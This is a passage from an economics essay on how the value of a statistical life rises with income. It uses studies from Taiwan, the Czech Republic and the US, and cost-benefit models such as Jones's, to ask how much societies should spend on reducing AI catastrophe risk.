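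Yet a very high elasticity gives implausible results when researchers use it to estimate the VSL in poor countries from the US VSL. Hammitt and Robinson started from a US VSL of $6.3 million and compared the resulting estimates with the income an average person could expect over the rest of their life, in 2007 dollars adjusted for local prices.

| Country | Expected future income | VSL at η = 1 | VSL at η = 1.5 | VSL at η = 2 |
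|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | $302,731 | $1,728,500 | $905,400 | $474,300 |
| China | $126,506 | $737,900 | $252,500 | $86,400 |
| India | $64,310 | $376,500 | $92,000 | $22,500 |
| Kenya | $35,410 | $211,600 | $38,800 | $7,100 |
| Ethiopia | $18,509 | $107,200 | $14,000 | $1,800 |

At an elasticity of 2, the VSL is below expected future income, the floor described earlier, in every country in the table except Mexico. At 1.5, it is below the floor only in Ethiopia. Ethiopia's VSL stays above the floor only if the elasticity between Ethiopia and the United States averages no more than about 1.4. The elasticity could still be 2 over part of that income range, for example among the poorest countries, but only if it is well below 1.4 over the rest.

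The argument from necessities has little bearing on rich countries, where most people can already afford food and shelter. If an American whose income rises from $56,000 to $560,000 has a reason to spend more on safety, it is a different one.

### Why an extra year keeps its value

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, offer a reason why willingness to pay would rise faster than income even among rich people. People buy the things they want most first, so each further purchase in a year adds less benefit than the one before. Hall and Jones ask whether someone who is getting older and richer would prefer a third car, another television and more clothes, or an extra year of life. An extra year would let that person enjoy everything they can afford for longer.

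They put this into a formula for the benefit, or utility, that a person gets from a year in which they consume c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

Here θ is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if θ = 1 and a quarter as much if θ = 2. (At θ = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c.) The constant ū is the value of being alive apart from what one consumes, on a scale where death counts as zero. In most of economics such a constant cancels out because people are comparing one purchase with another, but it matters when they compare living with dying. Hall and Jones note that many earlier studies left it out. Without it, θ has to be below one to keep the value of life positive, and the value of a year of life then rises exactly in proportion to consumption.

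The value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the benefit of one extra dollar. Suppose a person has 40 years left to live and a VSL of $10 million. Each year is then worth $250,000. If the person consumes about $42,000 a year, v is about 6.

Suppose consumption rises tenfold, from 1 (today's level) to 10. If θ = 1, then v(c) = ū + ln c. Today v is 6, so ū is 6, and v rises to 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. If θ = 2, then v(c) = ū × c − 1. For v to be 6 today, ū must be 7, and v rises to 7 × 10 − 1, or 69. The value of a year in dollars is v times consumption, so it rises by a factor of 8.3 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 14, if θ = 1, and by a factor of 69 × 10 ÷ 6, or 115, if θ = 2.

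| θ | v after a tenfold rise | Value of a year of life | Share of a year's consumption the person would give up to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, any θ | 6 | $250,000 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | $1.4 million | 1.3% |
| 1 | 8.3 | $3.5 million | 3.3% |
| 2 | 69 | $29 million | 22% |

At θ = 2, the person would give up more than a fifth of a year's spending to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives 28 percent, but this method is accurate only for small payments.

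Hall and Jones use the model to explain why Americans have spent a growing share of their resources on health. Health care rose from about 5 percent of total spending in 1950 to about 15 percent in 2000, and they project that the best share will probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century. Many economists attribute the growth to expensive new treatments, and others blame insurance that hides the cost from patients. Hall and Jones reply that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, despite very different health systems, and that somebody has to decide to invent and use expensive treatments. These points support their view but do not prove it, because health spending also depends on what medicine can do for the money. The share would stop rising if further spending no longer lengthened anyone's life.

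The result also depends on θ staying the same at incomes far above those anyone has studied. If AI creates new kinds of goods that people value as much as they once valued their first car, the value of extra consumption will fall more slowly than the formula implies, and the value of a year of life will rise less.

### Risk aversion as a lower limit

The model also shows how θ limits the elasticity of the VSL. The VSL is the benefit of staying alive divided by the benefit of an extra dollar. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by θ percent, and the benefit of being alive rises by 1/v percent. The elasticity of the VSL is therefore

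η = θ + 1/v(c)

At v = 6, the income elasticity is about 1.2 if θ = 1 and 2.2 if θ = 2. It always exceeds θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because being alive has a positive value. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) and Kaplow (2005) reached the same conclusion without assuming this formula for u(c).

Economists estimate θ from separate evidence, such as how people insure, invest and work. Kniesner and colleagues put it at about 2. They argue that their estimates of the elasticity are consistent with this value, unlike those from the pooled studies. But Hammitt and colleagues report that the lowest estimates of θ are around 1 and many are above 5, and they conclude that the theory narrows the possible range of the elasticity very little.

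Even so, the formula makes the low estimates of the elasticity hard to accept. An elasticity of 0.55, which Masterman and Viscusi recommend for growth within a rich country, would require θ to be about 0.4, well below the lowest of these estimates of θ. Either the low elasticities are wrong or people's choices about money do not reveal the θ that matters for their lives. The second is possible if, for example, people turn down small gambles because they hate losing, which would make θ look higher than it is.

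*Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income* (Evans and Smith, 2010) finds that the elasticity can be lower than θ if people can change how many hours they work, or if work and consumption are linked closely enough that a change in one alters the benefit of the other. Someone who earns more can take part of the gain as time off. They then have less extra money to spend, so the value of an additional dollar falls more slowly than it would if their hours were fixed. This exception makes a low elasticity possible but does not show that the true one is low.

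### A growing share of income for AI safety

If the elasticity is above one, a public made rich by AI will be willing to spend a larger share of its income on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The average American, who would now pay $960 a year (1.7 percent of income) to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, would at ten times that income pay about $30,000 a year (5.4 percent) if the elasticity is 1.5, and about $48,000 (8.6 percent) if it is 1.7.

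If willingness to pay rises faster than income, rules that slow down AI become easier to justify as people get richer, even though the cost of the rules grows with the economy. Today, the rule that costs everyone 1 percent of income has to cut each person's annual risk of death by about 6 in 100,000 to be justified. At ten times the income, it would have to cut that risk by only 1.8 in 100,000 if the elasticity is 1.5, and by 1.2 in 100,000 if it is 1.7. If the elasticity is below one, the required cut grows with income. A regulator who expects incomes to grow quickly could therefore reach opposite conclusions about future rules depending on which elasticity they choose.

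Hall and Jones's model also gives the share of total spending that a society should devote to saving lives, as opposed to what it would pay for one fixed cut in risk. In the simple version of the model, the best ratio of life-saving spending to all other spending equals v multiplied by e, where e is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when life-saving spending rises by 1 percent. Suppose e is 0.01 for spending on AI safety, a figure chosen only for illustration. At v = 6 the best ratio is 0.06, so about 6 percent of total spending should go to safety. After a tenfold rise in consumption, the share should be about 8 percent if θ = 1 and 41 percent if θ = 2.

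These shares assume that extra money keeps lowering the risk as effectively as before. If researchers ran out of useful safety work, e would fall towards zero, and even a very rich, very worried society would have little reason to spend more. Slowing AI development is another way to reduce the risk, and its effectiveness depends on whether people use the extra time to make systems safer. Jones has since used the same utility function to study how much AI risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

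The measured elasticities come mostly from incomes far below those in these examples. The median income in the 2016 Chengdu survey was about $5,000 a year, and Costa and Kahn's data end in 1980. Kniesner and colleagues' data go up to a family income of about $118,000. If their straight line continued beyond that, a tenfold rise from $56,000 would multiply the VSL by about 15, and the share of income people would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would rise only from 1.7 to 2.6 percent. The share would be much larger at those incomes only if θ were well above one.

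## Which elasticity would apply to income growth from AI

AI would make the same people richer, so the natural elasticities to use are the high ones from studies that followed one population as its income grew, not the lower ones from studies that compared richer and poorer people at one time. But the high elasticities may include the effects of other changes over the same period. Taiwan has the best evidence on why the estimates differ, because Hammitt, Liu and Liu found both a high and a low elasticity for the same workers.

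### A high and a low elasticity from Taiwan

For each year, Hammitt and colleagues matched each of 10,000 to 13,000 full-time workers from a government survey to the death rate in one of 26 industries. In 1982, workers earned about 1.6 percent more for each extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. By 1995 they earned 6.4 percent more, and real wages had doubled. The VSL rose about fivefold, from $0.9 million in 1982 to $4.8 million in 1997, in 1991 dollars. Over the same period household earnings rose by 60 percent, and GDP per head grew about two and a half times.

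They then estimated the elasticity in several ways.

| Method | Measure of income | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly averages | Household earnings | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Yearly averages | GDP per head | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| Yearly averages, holding average job risk fixed | Household earnings | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Yearly averages, holding average job risk fixed | GDP per head | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Two-stage method, worker by worker | Household earnings | 0.65 to 0.91 |

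Holding job risk fixed makes a large difference because the death rate at work halved over the period. But this adjustment may remove part of the effect of income, because workers may have wanted more safety as they got richer and employers may have responded by making jobs safer. When income is measured by GDP per head, the adjusted elasticity is close to Costa and Kahn's figure for the United States, but too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

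The two-stage method is meant to separate changes in workers' willingness to pay for safety from changes in the jobs available to them. More dangerous jobs pay more, and workers who care a lot about safety choose safer ones. The VSL that researchers observe is the trade-off between money and risk at the job a worker chose, so it depends on the jobs available as well as on the worker's preferences. In Taiwan, the jobs available changed a great deal over 16 years, as both wages and the extra pay for each unit of risk rose. Comparing average VSLs from different years mixes these changes with changes in willingness to pay.

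To separate them, Hammitt and colleagues estimated the menu for each year from the link between risk and pay. They predicted the job risk each worker would choose, given their age, sex, education, household size and household income, and used the menu to find the VSL at that risk. They then pooled all 184,968 workers and estimated how the predicted VSL varied with household income among workers of the same age, education, household size and predicted risk. An ordinary regression gave elasticities of 0.65 to 0.73. A version that allows for workers choosing risk and VSL together gave 0.75 to 0.91. All are significantly below one, and they conclude that the true elasticity is no larger than one.

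This does not settle the matter, because of how the method predicts each worker's VSL. The wage equation for a given year applies the same percentage premium for danger to everyone, so a worker with twice the predicted wage gets exactly twice the predicted VSL. If high earners valued safety far more than in proportion to their pay, the method could not detect it within a year. Yet most of the variation in income that the method uses is within years. In a typical year the standard deviation of household income was about 60 percent of the average, as large as the whole rise in the average from 1982 to 1997. The estimated elasticity therefore depends heavily on how closely a worker's predicted wage follows household income. The two are only loosely linked, because the average worker brought in only 33 to 44 percent of household income, and this alone tends to pull the elasticity below one.

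The low elasticity also leaves most of the rise in the VSL unexplained. If household income grows by 60 percent and the elasticity is 0.91, the VSL should grow by about half, but it grew fivefold. An older and better-educated workforce accounts for some of the difference, but the fall in job risk should have lowered the VSL, because in the preferred version workers in safer jobs have a lower VSL. The method assumes that workers' attitudes to safety stayed the same, so it cannot attribute the remainder to a change in them.

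Hammitt and colleagues also suggest that young people may have moved in large numbers to new industries such as microelectronics for the career prospects, and that old, dangerous industries such as steelmaking may then have raised pay to keep their workers. Some of the apparent premium for danger would then be compensation for poor career prospects. Reasons like this almost certainly make the raw elasticities of 2 to 5 too high. The corrected figure is best read as another comparison of richer and poorer workers, and it agrees with the others.

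### The repeated Czech surveys

Alberini and Ščasný (2021), in *On the validity of the estimates of the VSL from contingent valuation*, used a survey instead of labour-market data. In 2014 and 2019 they gave the same online questionnaire to Czechs aged 45 to 60, asking whether they would pay a stated price to lower their risk of dying from cancer. They raised the prices only in line with inflation, whereas the Chengdu researchers used far higher opening prices in their later survey. The VSL was about €3.0 million in 2014 and €4.2 million in 2019, or 1.41 times as high. Respondents' average household income was 57 percent higher in 2019, so the elasticity is ln 1.41 ÷ ln 1.57, or about 0.77.

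*Determinants of willingness-to-pay for cancer risk avoidance* (2019), a report for the European Chemicals Agency, which paid for the surveys, puts growth in Czech real GDP per head over the five years at 19 percent, far below the 57 percent rise in income between the two surveys. The rest of the rise arose because the 2019 survey happened to recruit better-off people. A third of them had a college degree, against 15 percent in 2014. Comparing the two VSLs with national income growth would therefore have wrongly given an elasticity of about 2. Large, representative samples, such as the censuses that Costa and Kahn used, are much less exposed to this error.

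It also means the 0.77 comes mostly from comparing different people. Within each survey, richer respondents were willing to pay more than poorer ones, with an elasticity of 0.74 in 2014 and 0.52 in 2019. Once the researchers accounted for income, the difference in willingness to pay between the two years disappeared. That is evidence against a general shift in attitudes over those five years, but 19 percent growth is too little to show how willingness to pay responds when a whole country gets much richer.

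### Lasting and temporary income

One explanation allows both bodies of evidence to be roughly right. *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life* (Aldy and Smyth, 2014) simulates 10,000 Americans from the age of 20. Each person's wage rises and falls, sometimes permanently and sometimes for a single year, and each person decides how much to work, spend and save. The paper then calculates what each person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death.

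Across these simulated people, the VSL had an elasticity of 0.55 with respect to the income they earned that year, and 1.7 with respect to the lasting part of their wage. A single good year does little for a person's lifetime prospects, so it has little effect on the VSL. People with higher wages also work longer hours, so incomes differ by more than wages do, which lowers the elasticity with respect to income. When Aldy and Smyth raised the whole population's starting wage by between 10 and 200 percent, the elasticity was 1.56.

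Economic growth is more like that last experiment than a comparison between neighbours. But Aldy and Smyth assumed that relative risk aversion is 2, which largely guarantees an elasticity above one when everyone gets richer. The large gap between the two kinds of elasticity is more informative than the figure of 1.56. The elasticity with respect to lasting wages also falls with age, from 2.0 at 30 to 0.8 at 60, because 60-year-olds have fewer working years left to benefit from a higher wage.

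Age matters because AI may raise incomes quickly. Costa and Kahn's elasticity compares different generations, since the men in their 1980 census data were all too young to appear in their 1940 data. Taiwan's GDP per head grew by about 7 percent a year. A tenfold rise takes about 35 years at that pace, but under 13 at 20 percent a year. People who lived through a tenfold rise in 13 years would have formed their habits and views of risk when they were much poorer.

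### What else changes as a country grows richer

Longer lives probably explain only a small part of the rise in the VSL among people of working age. Aldy and Smyth gave their simulated black Americans the life expectancy of white Americans, about five years longer, and this closed less than a tenth of the gap between the two groups' highest VSLs. Giving them white Americans' wages closed more than nine-tenths of it. A 20-year-old gives little weight to extra years that come half a century later. In theory, a fall in other risks of death should lower the VSL slightly, because someone who is likely to die soon anyway has less reason to hold on to their money.

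Attitudes to safety could matter much more, and they may explain the steep rise in Chengdu. If people there came to expect more safety because the whole city was getting richer, the elasticity for AI growth should include that change, even though a comparison between neighbours would miss it. It should not include a change caused by the smog of 2013. With data from only two dates, it is hard to tell these causes apart.

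Average VSL and average income can rise together in a country even if no person's VSL depends on their own income. Inferring the individual relationship from the averages is called the ecological fallacy, and it is a serious problem for estimating how much more a rich person would pay than a poor one. But the averages are the right quantity for a regulator who wants to know how a whole country's demand for safety will change, provided that growth caused both averages to change.

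Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. In Taiwan the yearly VSL fell by a third between 1995 and 1997 while GDP per head kept growing. Pooling all 16 years to smooth such swings gives a roughly threefold rise in the VSL between 1982 and 1997, compared with fivefold in the yearly estimates. Researchers disagree even more about the general level of the VSL. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) found that correcting for unpublished results lowers the average VSL from wage-risk studies by 70 to 80 percent. *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* attributes such large corrections to using only the one estimate from each study that its authors or a reviewer judged best. But Costa and Kahn and the Taiwan researchers applied one method to every year, so selective publication cannot have produced their trends.

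Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) make a broader criticism in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*. They argue that taking the median of widely different results gives an illusion of consensus and hides how unreliable the underlying estimates are. They also argue that wage-risk studies understate the compensation workers require for dangerous jobs. These studies measure the gap in pay between safe and dangerous jobs, which equals that compensation only if employers would hire the same number of people at any wage. Since employers hire fewer people when wages rise, the gap is too small.

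Two of their other objections affect estimates of the elasticity. Wage-risk studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, yet governments pay experts to find this out. Poor workers who are desperate for a job may also accept a dangerous one for low pay, so their wages are a poor measure of what safety is worth to them. As a country develops, workers probably learn more about the dangers and gain more bargaining power. The wage premium for danger would then grow even if nobody's willingness to pay had changed, and the estimated elasticity over time would be too high. These objections don't provide a better estimate, but they are a good reason to distrust any elasticity quoted to two decimal places.

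For growth that lasts and reaches most people, an elasticity between about 1 and 1.5 fits the evidence better than one near 0.5. The lowest estimates use income in a single year and comparisons between people, both of which probably understate how much a country's willingness to pay responds to lasting growth. The estimates of 3 and above probably include changes that income didn't cause. The elasticity could still be somewhat below 1.

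### A tenfold rise in income

Suppose a person has an income of $85,000, close to US GDP per head, and a VSL of $10 million, which Stanford GSB (2026) reports the US government generally uses for safety rules. Multiplying the VSL by a 1 percent risk of death gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 to avoid the risk, or about 118 percent of a year's income. The person's income then rises to $850,000.

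| Income elasticity (η) | New VSL | Would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk | Share of a year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $32 million | $316,000 | 37% |
| 1 | $100 million | $1,000,000 | 118% |
| 1.5 | $316 million | $3,160,000 | 372% |

The share is 96 percent at an elasticity of 0.91, the top of the corrected range for Taiwan, and 53 percent at 0.65. Two researchers who agree on today's VSL but use different elasticities can therefore differ tenfold on how much the same person will pay after AI has made them rich.

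A person could pay 372 percent of a year's income only by drawing on savings or paying over several years. Simple multiplication also overstates what people would pay to avoid a risk as large as 1 percent. The shares are more useful for showing how demand for safety would shift than for forecasting payments.

No study covers fast growth from a high income either. Taiwan and Chengdu are the closest precedents for fast growth, but both were emerging from poverty, and Taiwan's GDP per head was only about $13,000 in 1997, in 1991 dollars. The United States from 1940 to 1980 is closer in income but grew more slowly.

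### Who receives the income

The table assumes that everyone's income rises tenfold, but AI may raise some people's incomes more than others'. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will go to the owners of computers, robots and other capital. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. They cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything.

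AI could also affect different workers' wages very differently. In the model in Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, GDP rises but wages fall in absolute terms for people whose work AI can do. Wages for people such as nurses and teachers keep pace with GDP, and wages for the engineers who build AI rise faster. The estimates in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) are more optimistic. They imply that further automation would raise the average wage, even as it reduced US workers' share of national income, which fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The paper says wages in some sectors could still fall.

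If a few people received most of the income growth from AI, average income would be a poor guide to what most people can pay. For example, average income could rise tenfold, from $85,000 to $850,000, while nine people in ten still earn $85,000 and the tenth earns about $7.7 million.

| Income elasticity (η) | Average payment if everyone gains equally | Average payment if one in ten gets all the growth | What each of the other nine would pay |
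|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $316,000 | $185,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | $3.2 million | $8.8 million | $100,000 |

If all the income gains from AI went to the richest tenth of people, everyone else would pay what they pay now, whatever the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, the average payment would be higher than with equal growth, but almost all of it would come from the richest tenth, who would each have to be willing to pay $87 million, about 11 years of their income, to avoid a 1 percent risk. At an elasticity of 0.5, the average payment would be about 40 percent lower than with equal growth. A government that applied any elasticity to average income in this case would badly overstate what the typical voter can afford.

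But unequal growth can also make protection cheaper for most people. If the gains from AI go mostly to the owners of capital, they bear most of the cost of a rule that slows its development. Workers whose wages AI would push down might gain from the delay as well as from the lower risk. But those workers would find safety expensive if the government funded it by taxing wages. A basic income funded by taxes on capital, one of the policies that Growiec and colleagues favour, would bring the outcome closer to that of equally shared growth.

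The gap between average output and what families receive is a practical problem even without AI. In Taiwan, household earnings grew far more slowly than GDP per head, partly because households had fewer working members. The raw elasticity is nearly twice as high with earnings as with GDP, so a regulator who estimated it using one and applied it to a forecast of the other would make a large error.

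### What evidence would settle the question

The best data would come from repeatedly asking the same representative sample of people about their willingness to pay as their incomes change. The OECD describes this as the ideal and says that no such data exist. Until they do, repeated surveys like the Czech ones are the nearest substitute, if researchers keep the questions and real prices the same, match the samples to the population, and wait long enough for incomes to change substantially. They would also need to ask about both lasting income and this year's income.

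The most useful study would compare people whose incomes grew with people whose incomes didn't, in the same country over the same years. If willingness to pay rose just as much among those who gained nothing, attitudes or safety campaigns caused the increase, and the high elasticities estimated from changes over time are misleading. If it rose mainly among those who gained, and proportionally more than their incomes, the elasticity is above one. Lottery winners and people in long-running basic income trials would provide a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money, but even a large trial pays far too little to show what happens at $850,000 a year.

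Wage-risk researchers could do something similar with randomly assigned safety inspections. Estimates from several different decades would show whether the wage premium for dangerous work grows faster than wages. If AI raises some people's incomes quickly and leaves others behind, researchers could compare how the two groups' willingness to pay changes, but only if they have measured it before the incomes diverge.

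## The case that today's values already justify large spending on AI risk

Economists dispute how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer, but some argue that the VSL at today's incomes already justifies far more spending on AI safety than occurs now, even if people care only about their own lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the fullest version of this argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile under most assumptions, which is more than $310 billion a year for the United States. The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing the risk of extinction from AI in 2024, according to an estimate in *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next.

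### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans and which he estimates carried a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. People stayed at home, businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or so is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it could make sense. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

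Jones concedes that the 4 percent shows what happened, not what was sensible. In 2020, he tried to work out the sensible amount with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow. Assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent, they found that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

The comparison with Covid has other limits. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference response to Jones, the New York Fed economist Lashkari notes that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, but neither is true of AI. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on it, although its trends are easier to predict and its disasters more concrete than those of AI.

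The VSL provides a firmer starting point. At a VSL of $10 million, an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Jones spreads that sum over the two decades in which the danger might arrive and gets about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most that people would pay to eliminate the risk. How much they should spend also depends on how far the spending reduces it.

### Jones's model

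Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or never will. Safety spending lowers the chance of the bad outcome, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. The person should go on spending until one more dollar of safety is worth no more than one more dollar of consumption. At that point

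s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is what a person's remaining life is worth to them, measured in years of consumption. If that life is worth $10 million and consumption per person is $56,000 a year, the value of life is about 180 years of consumption.

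Jones makes a quick estimate using figures that he considers low. He assumes a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk only to 0.9999 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best share is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people have already spent. The baseline assumes that half of the risk would remain whatever anyone did, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes this as a year's GDP cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range.

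| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Relative risk aversion (θ) is 2 throughout, and future generations count for nothing unless stated. At the baseline, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

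| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
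| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Across the simulations, the best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of them and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones raises the top of the range for the risk from 2 to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent and the proportion of simulations with a best share of zero falls to 12.8 percent.

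These figures come from a version dated March 2025, and the August slides repeat the simulation results. The abstract of Jones's later chapter in a University of Chicago Press book repeats the 4 percent, 0.3 percent, $100,000 and 5 percent figures and the conclusion about spending at least 1 percent. The only notable change is that experts' concern now covers "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

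### Why a third of the simulations give zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth. In Jones's model this happens if

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × number of years) × (removable risk × value of life) < 1

The value of life here is about 120 rather than 180, because a 40-year-old has only 30 years left after the ten years and people discount the future a little. The baseline gives (0.5 × 10) × (0.005 × 120) = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If either the removable risk or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

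The simulations draw the risk, the share of it that spending could remove and the effectiveness of that spending from ranges that start at zero, so many runs multiply two or three small numbers. The value of life varies only threefold, so it has much less to do with why optimal spending is zero in some runs.

Each simulation finds the best spending for someone who knows that its assumptions are true. A government doesn't know which assumptions are true and has to choose one amount for all the cases, so the average of 8.1 percent is not a recommended budget. The simulations where the best spending is zero mean that an uncertain government may later turn out to have wasted its money, not that it should spend nothing.

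### A mismatch between years and decades

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the VSL used to calculate it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, at a GDP of $85,000 per person. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 to each person at a VSL of $10 million, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones uses a person's income over a whole decade to calculate what the spending achieves, but he divides by a single year's consumption to calculate what life is worth. This makes the value of life about ten times too high compared with the cost. If both cover the decade, the 3 in the test above becomes 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero at the baseline and in most of the simulations.

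The 1.8 percent in the quick answer must also be spread over a decade. It is a share of one year's GDP, so it comes to about 0.18 percent a year. For the United States that is still about $56 billion a year, more than 500 times what the whole world spent on AI risk in 2024.

The $100,000 calculation still holds, and it gives a test for any budget. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which would be worth it if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. A smaller budget of $100 billion a year, which Jones describes in his slides as straightforward to justify, would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 points.

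Under Jones's baseline, spending 1 percent of GDP a year would lower the risk by just over 0.03 percentage points, so it would fail the test. But that baseline assumes that the first billion dollars reduce risk hardly more than a billion spent after the first ten trillion. The case for large spending depends on the first billions doing far more, which they probably would because the field now spends so little.

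### Where income enters

Income affects Jones's answer through the ratio of the value of life to consumption, which he holds near 180. If incomes rise tenfold, the earlier elasticity estimates imply that this ratio would fall to about 57 at an income elasticity of 0.5, stay at 180 at an elasticity of 1, or rise to about 570 at 1.5. Jones's quick answer of 1.8 percent would fall to 0.6 percent in the first case, stay the same in the second, and rise to 5.4 percent in the third.

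Jones says that the ratio should be higher if AI speeds up growth. How much higher depends on when people pay. In his model they pay out of today's income to protect a richer future, but they could also wait and pay once they are rich. Hall and Jones's formula for the value of a year of life gives a ratio for each situation. The figures below assume that the ratio today is 180, that the person has 40 years left, and that consumption is ten times today's level in all 40 years.

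| θ | Pays now, rich later | Pays after becoming rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 353 | 112 |
| 1 | 272 | 272 |
| 2 | 216 | 2,160 |

At Jones's θ of 2, being ten times richer makes a future year of life only a fifth better, because people buy the most valuable things first. Economic growth from AI would therefore raise what people should pay today by only about a fifth. Once they are ten times richer, however, an extra dollar is worth so little to them that the value of a year of life, relative to annual consumption, is twelve times today's.

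With a low θ, the pattern reverses. Lashkari questions Jones's choice of θ, arguing that an income elasticity between 0.5 and 1 implies a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8. If so, the prospect of AI growth is a strong reason to spend on safety now, while people who are already rich would spend a smaller share than people do today.

### The standard government test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman reach a similar conclusion with the method US agencies use to judge safety rules. They avoid relying on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, because it could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny cuts in the risk of extinction, and no democratic government could keep that up. They therefore count only American lives and ordinary willingness to pay.

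A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Published estimates of the risk over the next 100 years are 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of being killed by one in the next decade. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

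Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, vaccine research, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that together these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the Department of Transportation's lowest VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefits arrive after ten years and are discounted at 7 percent a year, they are worth $646 billion today. About $517 billion of this goes to people already alive, which is more than the measures would cost.

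These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, so the benefits of the whole package are weak evidence for the value of each part. But the $10 billion is easy to justify, because even on the cautious assumptions it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If the AI risk is about 1 percent a decade, that is less than 1/600 of the AI risk.

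### Giving up most of a much larger income

The largest estimates come from Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain that advanced AI is safe. They assume that AI makes the economy grow by between 5 and 40 percent a year, and that θ is 1. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people would give up about 70 percent or more. In the baseline, with growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, they would give up 87.5 percent.

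With θ = 1, the share of consumption that people keep follows from a short formula:

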